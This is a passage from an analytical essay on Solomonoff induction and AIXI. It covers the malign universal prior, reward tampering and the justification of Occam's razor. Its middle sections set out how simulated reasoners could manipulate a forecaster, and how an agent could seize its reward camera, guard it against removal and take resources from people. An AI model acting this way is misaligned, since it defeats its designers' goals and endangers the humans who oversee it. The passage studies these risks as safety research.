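For this to matter, the roundabout program has to be about as short as the honest one, which consists of our physics plus directions to the forecaster's sensor. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, offers a rough count based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours:

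- 6 bytes for the rules, in the most compact language he found
- 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life
- 2 bytes to say which cell to read and how often.

That makes 16 bytes, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. He compares this with at least a million bytes of information in the forecaster's situation, including that she is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision.

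The inhabitants can also ignore every forecaster they don't want to influence. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that favours their own world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases gains them 30 to 40 bits.

The million bytes probably exaggerate the case, because a short program can produce a long record, and the true explanation also generates most of the record from physics. The choice between the two explanations depends on whether the instructions for locating a sensor in our world are shorter than those for locating an output that somebody in the simulated world controls.

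An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the false predictions don't have to be written into the program. The program specifies the physics of a universe, and the inhabitants that arise from that physics decide to make the false predictions.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* makes a better objection, which is that the inhabitants can't see their own output. In the standard set-up, a machine writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so nothing in the simulated world depends on what the tape contains. Suppose the inhabitants know everything about their machine except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no experiment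 can reduce. Christiano answers that they can try a great many channels at once, using giant structures or extreme physical experiments, without finding out which one is right. He expects far more of the possible output rules to read from one of these than from one particular camera on Earth.

The *Response* also argues that getting the advantage through reasoners takes more bits than necessary. A program could directly search simulated worlds for important decisions and predict the data there, without any reasoners who might turn against the forecaster. In the exchange that followed, the objector estimated that the direct program would take about 30 bits and the route through reasoners 96. Christiano thought it would be easier to specify a pattern that a civilisation could make on purpose than an important decision. Neither figure comes from an actual program, and the 66-bit difference between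 them amounts to a factor of 2⁶⁶ in weight.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it with less computation than the forecaster needs to use it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency.

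Dominance limits the damage to a pure forecaster, since all deceptive programs together can never add more bits to its total loss than the length of the correct explanation. But that loss may come all at once, and the inhabitants may need only one bad forecast before an irreversible decision. An agent is even more exposed, because a deceptive program loses no weight for a false prediction about an action that the agent then avoids. Bad priors that block exploration persist for the same reason.

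### Wyeth's change of mind

Early in 2025 Wyeth rejected Christiano's argument because he thought that being inside someone's simulation added complexity to ordinary physics, and that the universal prior would penalise this added complexity. By April he had changed his mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

Wyeth changed his mind because the agent is outside its world. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. They could equally come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the true explanation needs extra bits to specify an inhabited planet and a particular robot. Simulators who care only about decision makers would simulate nothing else, so an explanation that involves them can leave out most of those bits. The argument works only if describing the simulators' physics takes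 fewer bits than this saves. Wyeth isn't sure that it does, but he no longer sees a logical flaw in the argument.

He quotes Wei Dai, who goes further. Dai argues that if the simulators' world has the same physics as ours and contains a trillion copies of our planet, each copy has about the same weight as the original, so together they far outweigh it. This assumes that a description locating one copy is as short as one locating the original. Picking out one item among a trillion normally takes about 40 bits, which would cancel the advantage of having a trillion copies.

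Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The simulators' world must be simple, and intelligent life must appear in it fairly early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have vast computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. Rival simulators may have to coordinate. The hypothesis also becomes less likely, though slowly, as important moments pass without interference. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That tentative conclusion seems about right, because nobody can yet estimate the argument's main quantities to within dozens of bits.

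### The task and the signal

The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that engineers could teach the agent to avoid danger by punishing it whenever it nears a cliff. But the agent notices that a supervisor's hand moves towards a button before each punishment. "Cliff edges bring punishment" and "the button brings punishment" both fit all its experience. If the agent is ever alone near a cliff, it has a reason to test which is true. It will reach the edge without being punished, and its training will not have taught it that falling is dangerous.

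Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turn this ambiguity into a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its reward as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both explanations predict the same percepts.

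Cohen and his co-authors assume that the agent has no large built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended, so the camera explanation need not be the simpler one. This assumption is plausible for a prior based on program length, because both programs have to model the box and the camera and differ mainly in which number they copy. They also assume that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and that it would lose little reward by testing the explanations, whichever is true. For instance, it could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

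Suppose the box shows 0.5, the test reduces the agent's total reward by 0.01 if the box explanation is true, and the paper would give a reward of 1 at every step if the camera explanation is true. Even if the box explanation is ten bits shorter, the test is worthwhile when at least 21 steps remain. If it is 30 bits shorter, the test is worthwhile when at least about 21 million steps remain, which is eight months at one step per second. A modest difference in simplicity therefore does little to stop an agent with a long future from running the test.

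The test succeeds because the reward does come from the camera. The agent then gains by keeping the paper in place and stopping anyone from removing it. Cohen and his co-authors argue that it could always use more energy and other resources to make its control a little more secure, which would bring it into conflict with people who need those resources. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win such a conflict if winning is possible, and conclude that the outcome would probably be catastrophic.

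The designers cannot separate the two explanations by adding data, because any evidence about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and an explanation that refers to the channel will always fit. For example, if they covered the camera during training and sent the number on the box by another route, "the reward is whatever arrives by that route" would fit the new data as well.

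The most promising replies therefore change the agent instead of its data. One is to make it short-sighted. With a ten-bit bias and a horizon of 20 steps, the agent in the example never runs the test. The agent could also imitate people instead of maximising reward, or be pessimistic about explanations it has not tested. Each change gives up some of the reward that a far-sighted AIXI would pursue.

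Unlike the agent in the anvil case, this one makes no mistake when it holds up the paper. For a reward maximiser, reward is just the number in the percept, so the camera explanation is true. The designers lose out, because they wanted the world to go well and used the number only to communicate that goal.

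## Since 2016: whether simplicity does any work in the theory

A hundred-bit difference in length between two explanations can keep AIXI from ever trying an untested button. A difference with that much effect needs a justification, and defenders of the theory have offered several. Since 2016 Sterkenburg has argued that the results proved in the theory of prediction do not depend on the preference for short programs.

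### Weights that have to shrink

One argument for preferring simpler explanations is arithmetic. There are infinitely many computable explanations, and their weights can add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. The same reasoning applies to any positive weight, however small. On any measure of complexity that puts only finitely many explanations below each level, the weights must therefore tend to zero as complexity grows. This rules out giving all explanations equal weight or favouring the more complex ones at every level.

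This is much weaker than Occam's razor. Someone could draw up a list that starts with a million intricate theories of the city's traffic, put "the bridge is always clear" in place 1,000,001, and assign the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights shrink as required, but the simple rule gets almost nothing. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't fix how fast they shrink either. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, 1/(n(n + 1)) also add up to 1, and they give place 1,000 about a millionth, where repeated halving gives it about 10⁻³⁰¹.

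Any set of weights also defines a measure of simplicity. If each explanation of weight w is given a codeword of about −log₂ w bits, the explanations with high weights are the ones with short codewords. Sterkenburg concludes that "simple" is relative to a code, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution. Someone with a very odd prior can truthfully claim to prefer explanations that are simple in her own code. Justifying the razor therefore requires an independent reason for using one code rather than another.

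Rathmanner and Hutter offer indifference as that reason. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at each place in a program, every extra bit halves the program's weight. But the earlier example of the box with the apple, the orange and the carrot showed how much this depends on what one chooses to be indifferent about.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a subtler defence. Suppose a computable process with a short description draws the true hypothesis H with probability P(H), and H is typical of that process, meaning that no effective test marks it as exceptional. Then −log₂ P(H) is close to K(H). If the data are also typical of H, minimising total description length works about as well as applying Bayes' rule with the true P, but doesn't require knowing P.

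But typical hypotheses need not be simple. Suppose the process draws one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, all equally likely. Nearly all of them have a complexity of about 100 bits, so the weight 2^(−K) is about right for those. If the string of 100 zeros has a complexity of 20 bits, its weight is too high by a factor of 2⁸⁰. The length weights do little harm here because the overrated strings almost never come up, but that gives us little reason to expect simple strings. Length weights can also mislead when the data are untypical. If a fair coin produces twenty 0s in a row, description length favours "always 0", while Bayes' rule still favours the fair coin if its prior odds were better than about a million to one.

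### Small classes instead of simple hypotheses

Machine learning has an argument for Occam's razor that makes no assumption about how simple the world is. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reconstructs it for learners that sort things into two kinds. A sequel of the same name (2026) gives the example of a program that must sort an underwater camera's pictures into sea bass and everything else, using the object's size and brightness.

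The learner fixes a class of candidate rules in advance, say all straight lines across a plot of size against brightness. It then picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled pictures. The danger is that a rule fits those pictures by luck, and a more varied class gives luck more chances. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this variety. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. If the pictures are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then with probability 1 − δ the error rate of every rule in the class differs from its true error rate by at most a constant times

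√((d + log(1/δ)) / m),

where d is the VC dimension and m the number of labelled pictures. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists. So a learner who wants the guarantee has to keep the class small, whatever the sea bass are like.

Simplicity here is a property of the class, and the individual rules in it may be as complicated as one likes. With 1,024 rules and 1,000 pictures, there is a 95 per cent chance that every rule's observed error rate is within 7.3 percentage points of the truth, whether each rule takes ten bits to write down or a million. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, writing that the role of simplicity in such results was "only incidental". *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* discusses a recent version, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. A short formula can also define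 a large class. The sine waves sin(αx), for example, have a single adjustable number α, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

Sterkenburg concedes that someone who followed the advice all the way would end up with a class of one rule and nothing to learn, so prior knowledge has to determine how small a class can be while still being likely to contain a good rule. The argument also gives AIXI no support, because the commuter's percepts depend on her past choices and so are not independent draws, and because a class that contains every computable explanation is as large as a class can usefully be.

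The sequel comes closer to Solomonoff. The learner now lines up an endless series of classes, such as the polynomial curves of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives class n a weight w(n), with the weights adding up to at most 1. It picks the rule with the lowest sum of observed error and a penalty, which up to a constant is

√((dₙ − log w(n) − log δ) / m).

Each class of polynomials has its own guarantee, even though all the polynomials together have an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants such guarantees must accept a somewhat worse fit to the data in exchange for simplicity.

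When each class holds a single rule, dₙ is 0 and only the weight counts. Suppose a 20-bit rule gets 10 per cent of 1,000 pictures wrong and a 200-bit rule gets none wrong. If the weights are 2^(−length), a standard 95 per cent bound puts the true error of the short rule below 19.4 per cent and that of the long rule below 26.7 per cent, so the learner picks the short one. With 10,000 pictures the bounds are 13.0 and 8.4 per cent, and it picks the long one. But a learner that had swapped the two weights before seeing any pictures would have had an equally valid guarantee, and would have picked the long rule even with 1,000 pictures. For single rules, then, the theory requires the learner to commit to a preference in advance but doesn't specify which. The VC dimension of a class, by contrast, doesn't depend on the language used to write its rules. That part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't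 justify Solomonoff's weights, which apply to single programs rather than classes.

### The same priors written without program lengths

Sterkenburg's objection to Solomonoff's own theory starts from a representation theorem. The programs behind M come from tosses of a fair coin. If the coin instead gives a 1 two times out of three, a program of ten 1s has a weight of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, and a program of five 0s has a weight of (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004, so the longer program has about four times the weight.

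The priors that universal machines produce from tosses of the biased coin are exactly those that they produce from fair tosses. The same holds, given a technical condition on the machines, for any computable source of bits that gives no single endless sequence a positive probability. Sterkenburg had proved this more general version in 2017. The biased coin, like the fair one, therefore leads to the same priors as the mixture form, whose computable weights need not depend on program length. So every prior that one can derive by favouring short programs, one can also derive without favouring them.

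Sterkenburg's main argument starts from the fact that M's predictions, unlike those of other forecasters, converge to the truth for every computable law. The proof uses dominance, a property of the numbers that M assigns to strings, which stay the same however one writes M down. Dominance is thus the theory's answer to what makes for good prediction, and Sterkenburg finds it "not clear what Occam's razor adds to this answer".

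The mixture still works without Occam's razor. If we swap the weights of a 2-bit explanation and a 1,000-bit one, the mixture still dominates and learns both. The same is true if we rearrange the weights of the first billion explanations on the list.

A defender might answer that a second description doesn't make the first one false. The theorem doesn't change the fact that, on a given machine, M favours strings with short programs. I think this reply is correct, but a defender who makes it gives up the more important claim that M predicts well *because* of its bias towards short programs.

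### What the weights still decide

Convergence happens only in the long run. Until then, the weights matter, because a forecaster can fall behind explanation i by as much as −log₂ w(i) bits. After the swap, she may lose 1,000 bits on a law where she would otherwise have lost 2.

The weights that keep these losses low depend on how often each world occurs. Suppose there are four explanations. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the loss bounds are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and with equal weights they are 2 bits each. If the four worlds occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the unequal weights give a lower average bound of 1.75 bits. If all four worlds are equally common, the unequal weights give a higher average bound of 2.25 bits. In general, the average bound is lowest when the weights match the frequencies. So length weights reduce early losses if short explanations are true more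 often, which is the assumption that needs support.

The weights are easier to defend as a hedge. Suppose a critic knows a better set of weights, and a 500-bit program can compute the mixture that uses them. That mixture is on M's list, so M falls at most about 500 bits behind the critic, whatever the data. The defender then only has to believe that whatever anyone knows in advance about the world fits into a fairly short program, not that simple worlds are likelier. This guarantee also follows from dominance, but here the number of bits is a program length. The guarantee is quite useful over a million symbols but useless over the commuter's twenty mornings.

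Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, add something that doesn't depend on the machine at all. They take a statistical model with adjustable parameters and build one fixed program that picks parameter values at random, ever more finely, and prints data accordingly. For any data, the program's probability stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average over all parameter values. M dominates this program. For n independent observations that meet some standard conditions, it follows that

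−log M(data) ≤ (log loss of the best parameter values) + λ log n + a constant,

leaving out a smaller term that only lowers the bound. The constant pays for describing the model and does not grow with n. The learning coefficient λ measures how flexible the model is, and in ordinary models it is half the number of parameters. After a million observations, λ log n comes to about 100 bits for a model with ten parameters and about 1,000 bits for one with a hundred.

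Any other universal prior dominates the same program, so changing the weights changes the constant and leaves the λ log n term unchanged. That term is a penalty for flexibility, which arises because a model with more parameters spreads its probability over more possible data. The penalty is a real form of Occam's razor, though only in an upper bound, and it does not depend on giving short programs more weight.

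The objection applies differently to an agent. AIXI has no general guarantee of acting well that could be attributed to Occam's razor, and a dogmatic prior can fix its behaviour for life. The prior weights affect an agent's behaviour far more than they affect prediction, but preferring short programs doesn't ensure that this effect is useful.

### The hypothesis that rules out least

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues for choosing hypotheses by their weakness instead of their length. In his formalism a hypothesis is a set of basic facts joined by "and", and its length is the number of facts. Its extension is the set of all statements in the language that include those facts. The larger the extension, the weaker the hypothesis. A short hypothesis can still be very strong, as "All things are blue crabs" is.

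A task consists of situations and the decisions that are correct in them, and a hypothesis solves the task if it permits exactly the correct decisions. The learner sees a small task and hopes that its hypothesis also solves a larger one that contains it. Bennett advises it to choose the weakest hypothesis that solves the small task. (The empty hypothesis, which permits everything, usually fails because it permits wrong decisions in situations the learner has already seen.)

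Bennett's counterexample to the razor has six complete statements, built from facts labelled with letters. The one-fact hypothesis "z" and the two-fact hypothesis "j and k" both fit the known situations. Two of the six statements include z, and four include both j and k, so the longer hypothesis is weaker, meaning that it permits more statements. Three statements lie outside the known situations, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible sets of further correct decisions. "j and k" permits two of these three statements, and Bennett counts all four sets that can be formed from them. "z" permits none of the three, so he counts only the empty set. The probabilities of generalising are therefore 4/8 for "j and k" and 1/8 for "z". Each further statement that a hypothesis permits doubles this probability, so if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis is necessary and sufficient for the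 best chance of generalising.

The doubling depends on what counts as one task. Bennett defines a task as situations together with correct decisions, but in his proof he counts only sets of decisions. Suppose the larger task adds a single situation in which all three remaining statements are possible decisions. By his definition, "j and k" solves it only if the two statements it permits are correct and the third is not, while "z" solves it only if none of the three is correct. Each of these conditions holds in one case in eight. If one counts tasks as he defines them, every hypothesis that fits the known cases generalises equally often. Weakness then has an advantage only if one also assumes that every situation has some correct decision.

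Bennett also ran experiments on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output. Each operation has 16 correct strings. The program was given some of them, selected the weakest hypothesis that fitted and, separately, the shortest, and used each to try to reconstruct all 16. The table shows how often each reconstruction was exact.

| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
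|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, calls this a "110 – 500% improvement", but those figures are ratios, and the improvement is 10 to 400 per cent. Both extremes come from the runs with six strings, where success was rare and the margins of error were wide. With ten or fourteen strings, the weakest hypothesis reliably succeeded two to three times as often. This shows that length in this language was a poor guide to arithmetic. It can't confirm the theorem, because addition and multiplication are very regular tasks, not a random sample of all tasks.

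In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely because any other assumption would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. Solomonoff's defenders make the same appeal to indifference about bits, and both arguments are weak because the result depends on which things are treated as equally likely.

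His account of why simple hypotheses often generalise is more persuasive. If a language had a word for every possible fact, any hypothesis could be stated in one word, and all would be equally simple. Real languages have a limited vocabulary, and engineers and natural selection tend to favour vocabularies in which versatile, undemanding rules have short forms. Shortness and success are then correlated without one causing the other, just as riding in an ambulance is correlated with dying because severe injuries lead to both.

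Weakness couldn't simply replace program length in AIXI. A deterministic program predicts exactly one percept after every history, so all such programs rule out the same amount. Weakness is useful only for choosing among hypotheses that sometimes allow more than one next percept.

### Choosing without weights

Bennett still has the learner settle on one hypothesis, which the economist Charles Manski considers unnecessary. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) complains that advocates of Occam's razor have not asked whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. He and Jeff Dominitz also reject the weights in the Legg–Hutter score in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely, and point out that scientists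 find simplicity and complexity side by side, as when elementary particles make up galaxies.

The galaxies are a weak argument against Solomonoff induction, since a short program can generate an intricate world from simple laws. But whoever assigns the weights has to justify them, and none of the arguments so far does so.

Manski's alternative begins with a list of the states of the world that are credible given the evidence. The decision maker first discards any action that another action matches in every state and beats in at least one. If she has a credible probability for each state, she can maximise expected reward. If she doesn't, he describes two other rules:

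- *Maximin* picks the action whose worst outcome is best.
- *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an action in a state is the gap between what it earns there and what the best action would have earned.

Suppose the commuter knows only that the bridge has an average reward between 0.4 and 0.5, and the tunnel between 0.2 and 0.9. Under maximin, he picks the bridge, because its lowest possible average is 0.4 and the tunnel's is 0.2. Under minimax regret, he picks the tunnel, because it could earn at most 0.3 less than the bridge, while the bridge could earn 0.5 less than the tunnel. A planner who directs 1,000 cars can reduce the largest possible regret to less than 0.19 per car by sending 625 through the tunnel and 375 over the bridge. Manski, who favours minimax regret, likens splitting the cars to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

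Neither rule would help an agent that treats every computable environment as credible. Some environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so all policies tie under maximin. For any first action, some environment gives the lowest possible reward forever after it and the highest forever after the alternative, so every deterministic policy has the largest possible regret. The rules help only with a shorter list of environments, which someone has to choose. Manski admits that he can't define "credible", and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". AIXI's designer makes a similar but less visible judgement in choosing a universal machine.

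### A snowy morning

The three approaches can disagree even in a very small case. Suppose the commuter can also take a ferry, and so far she has driven only on dry mornings, when the bridge was always the right choice. On those mornings the bridge was the only toll-free route and the only one both lit and staffed, since the tunnel was lit but not staffed and the ferry was staffed but not lit. The rules "take a toll-free route" and "take a route that is lit and staffed" both fit her record.

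Today it is snowing. The bridge is still toll-free but dark, the tunnel is lit and staffed, and the ferry is neither toll-free nor lit. On foggy mornings, which she also hasn't encountered yet, only the bridge is toll-free, while the tunnel and the ferry are both lit and staffed.

The first rule is shorter, with one condition instead of two. It permits three combinations of weather and route (the bridge in all three kinds of weather), while the second permits four. If we count complete descriptions, as Bennett does in his example, the second rule is weaker in his sense. The ferry is certain to earn 0.7 today. Each rule implies that the route it specifies will earn 1 and that the other road will earn nothing.

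| | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toll-free" is right | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "Lit and staffed" is right | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The simplest hypothesis sends her over the bridge, the weakest sends her through the tunnel, and minimax regret puts her on the ferry.

An agent that weighs both rules by length, as AIXI does, agrees with one or another of these depending on the code. If the extra condition takes one bit, the odds favour the shorter rule 2 to 1 and the bridge is worth 0.67, so the agent takes the ferry. If the condition takes two bits, the odds are 4 to 1 and the bridge is worth 0.8, so the agent drives over it.

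The disagreement shrinks if more snowy mornings lie ahead, because one trip by road reveals which rule is right. With two mornings left, the weighing agent tries the bridge even at odds of 2 to 1, since that is worth 1.67 in total and two ferry trips are worth 1.4. Under minimax regret, if she doesn't choose by tossing a coin, she takes the ferry when up to three mornings are left. With four, she should try a road, because taking the ferry every morning could lose her 1.2 compared with knowing the right road, while a wrong first guess loses her only 1. Both roads are equally good first choices under minimax regret, and program length breaks the tie in favour of the bridge. If the bridge is the wrong choice, she loses one morning's reward.
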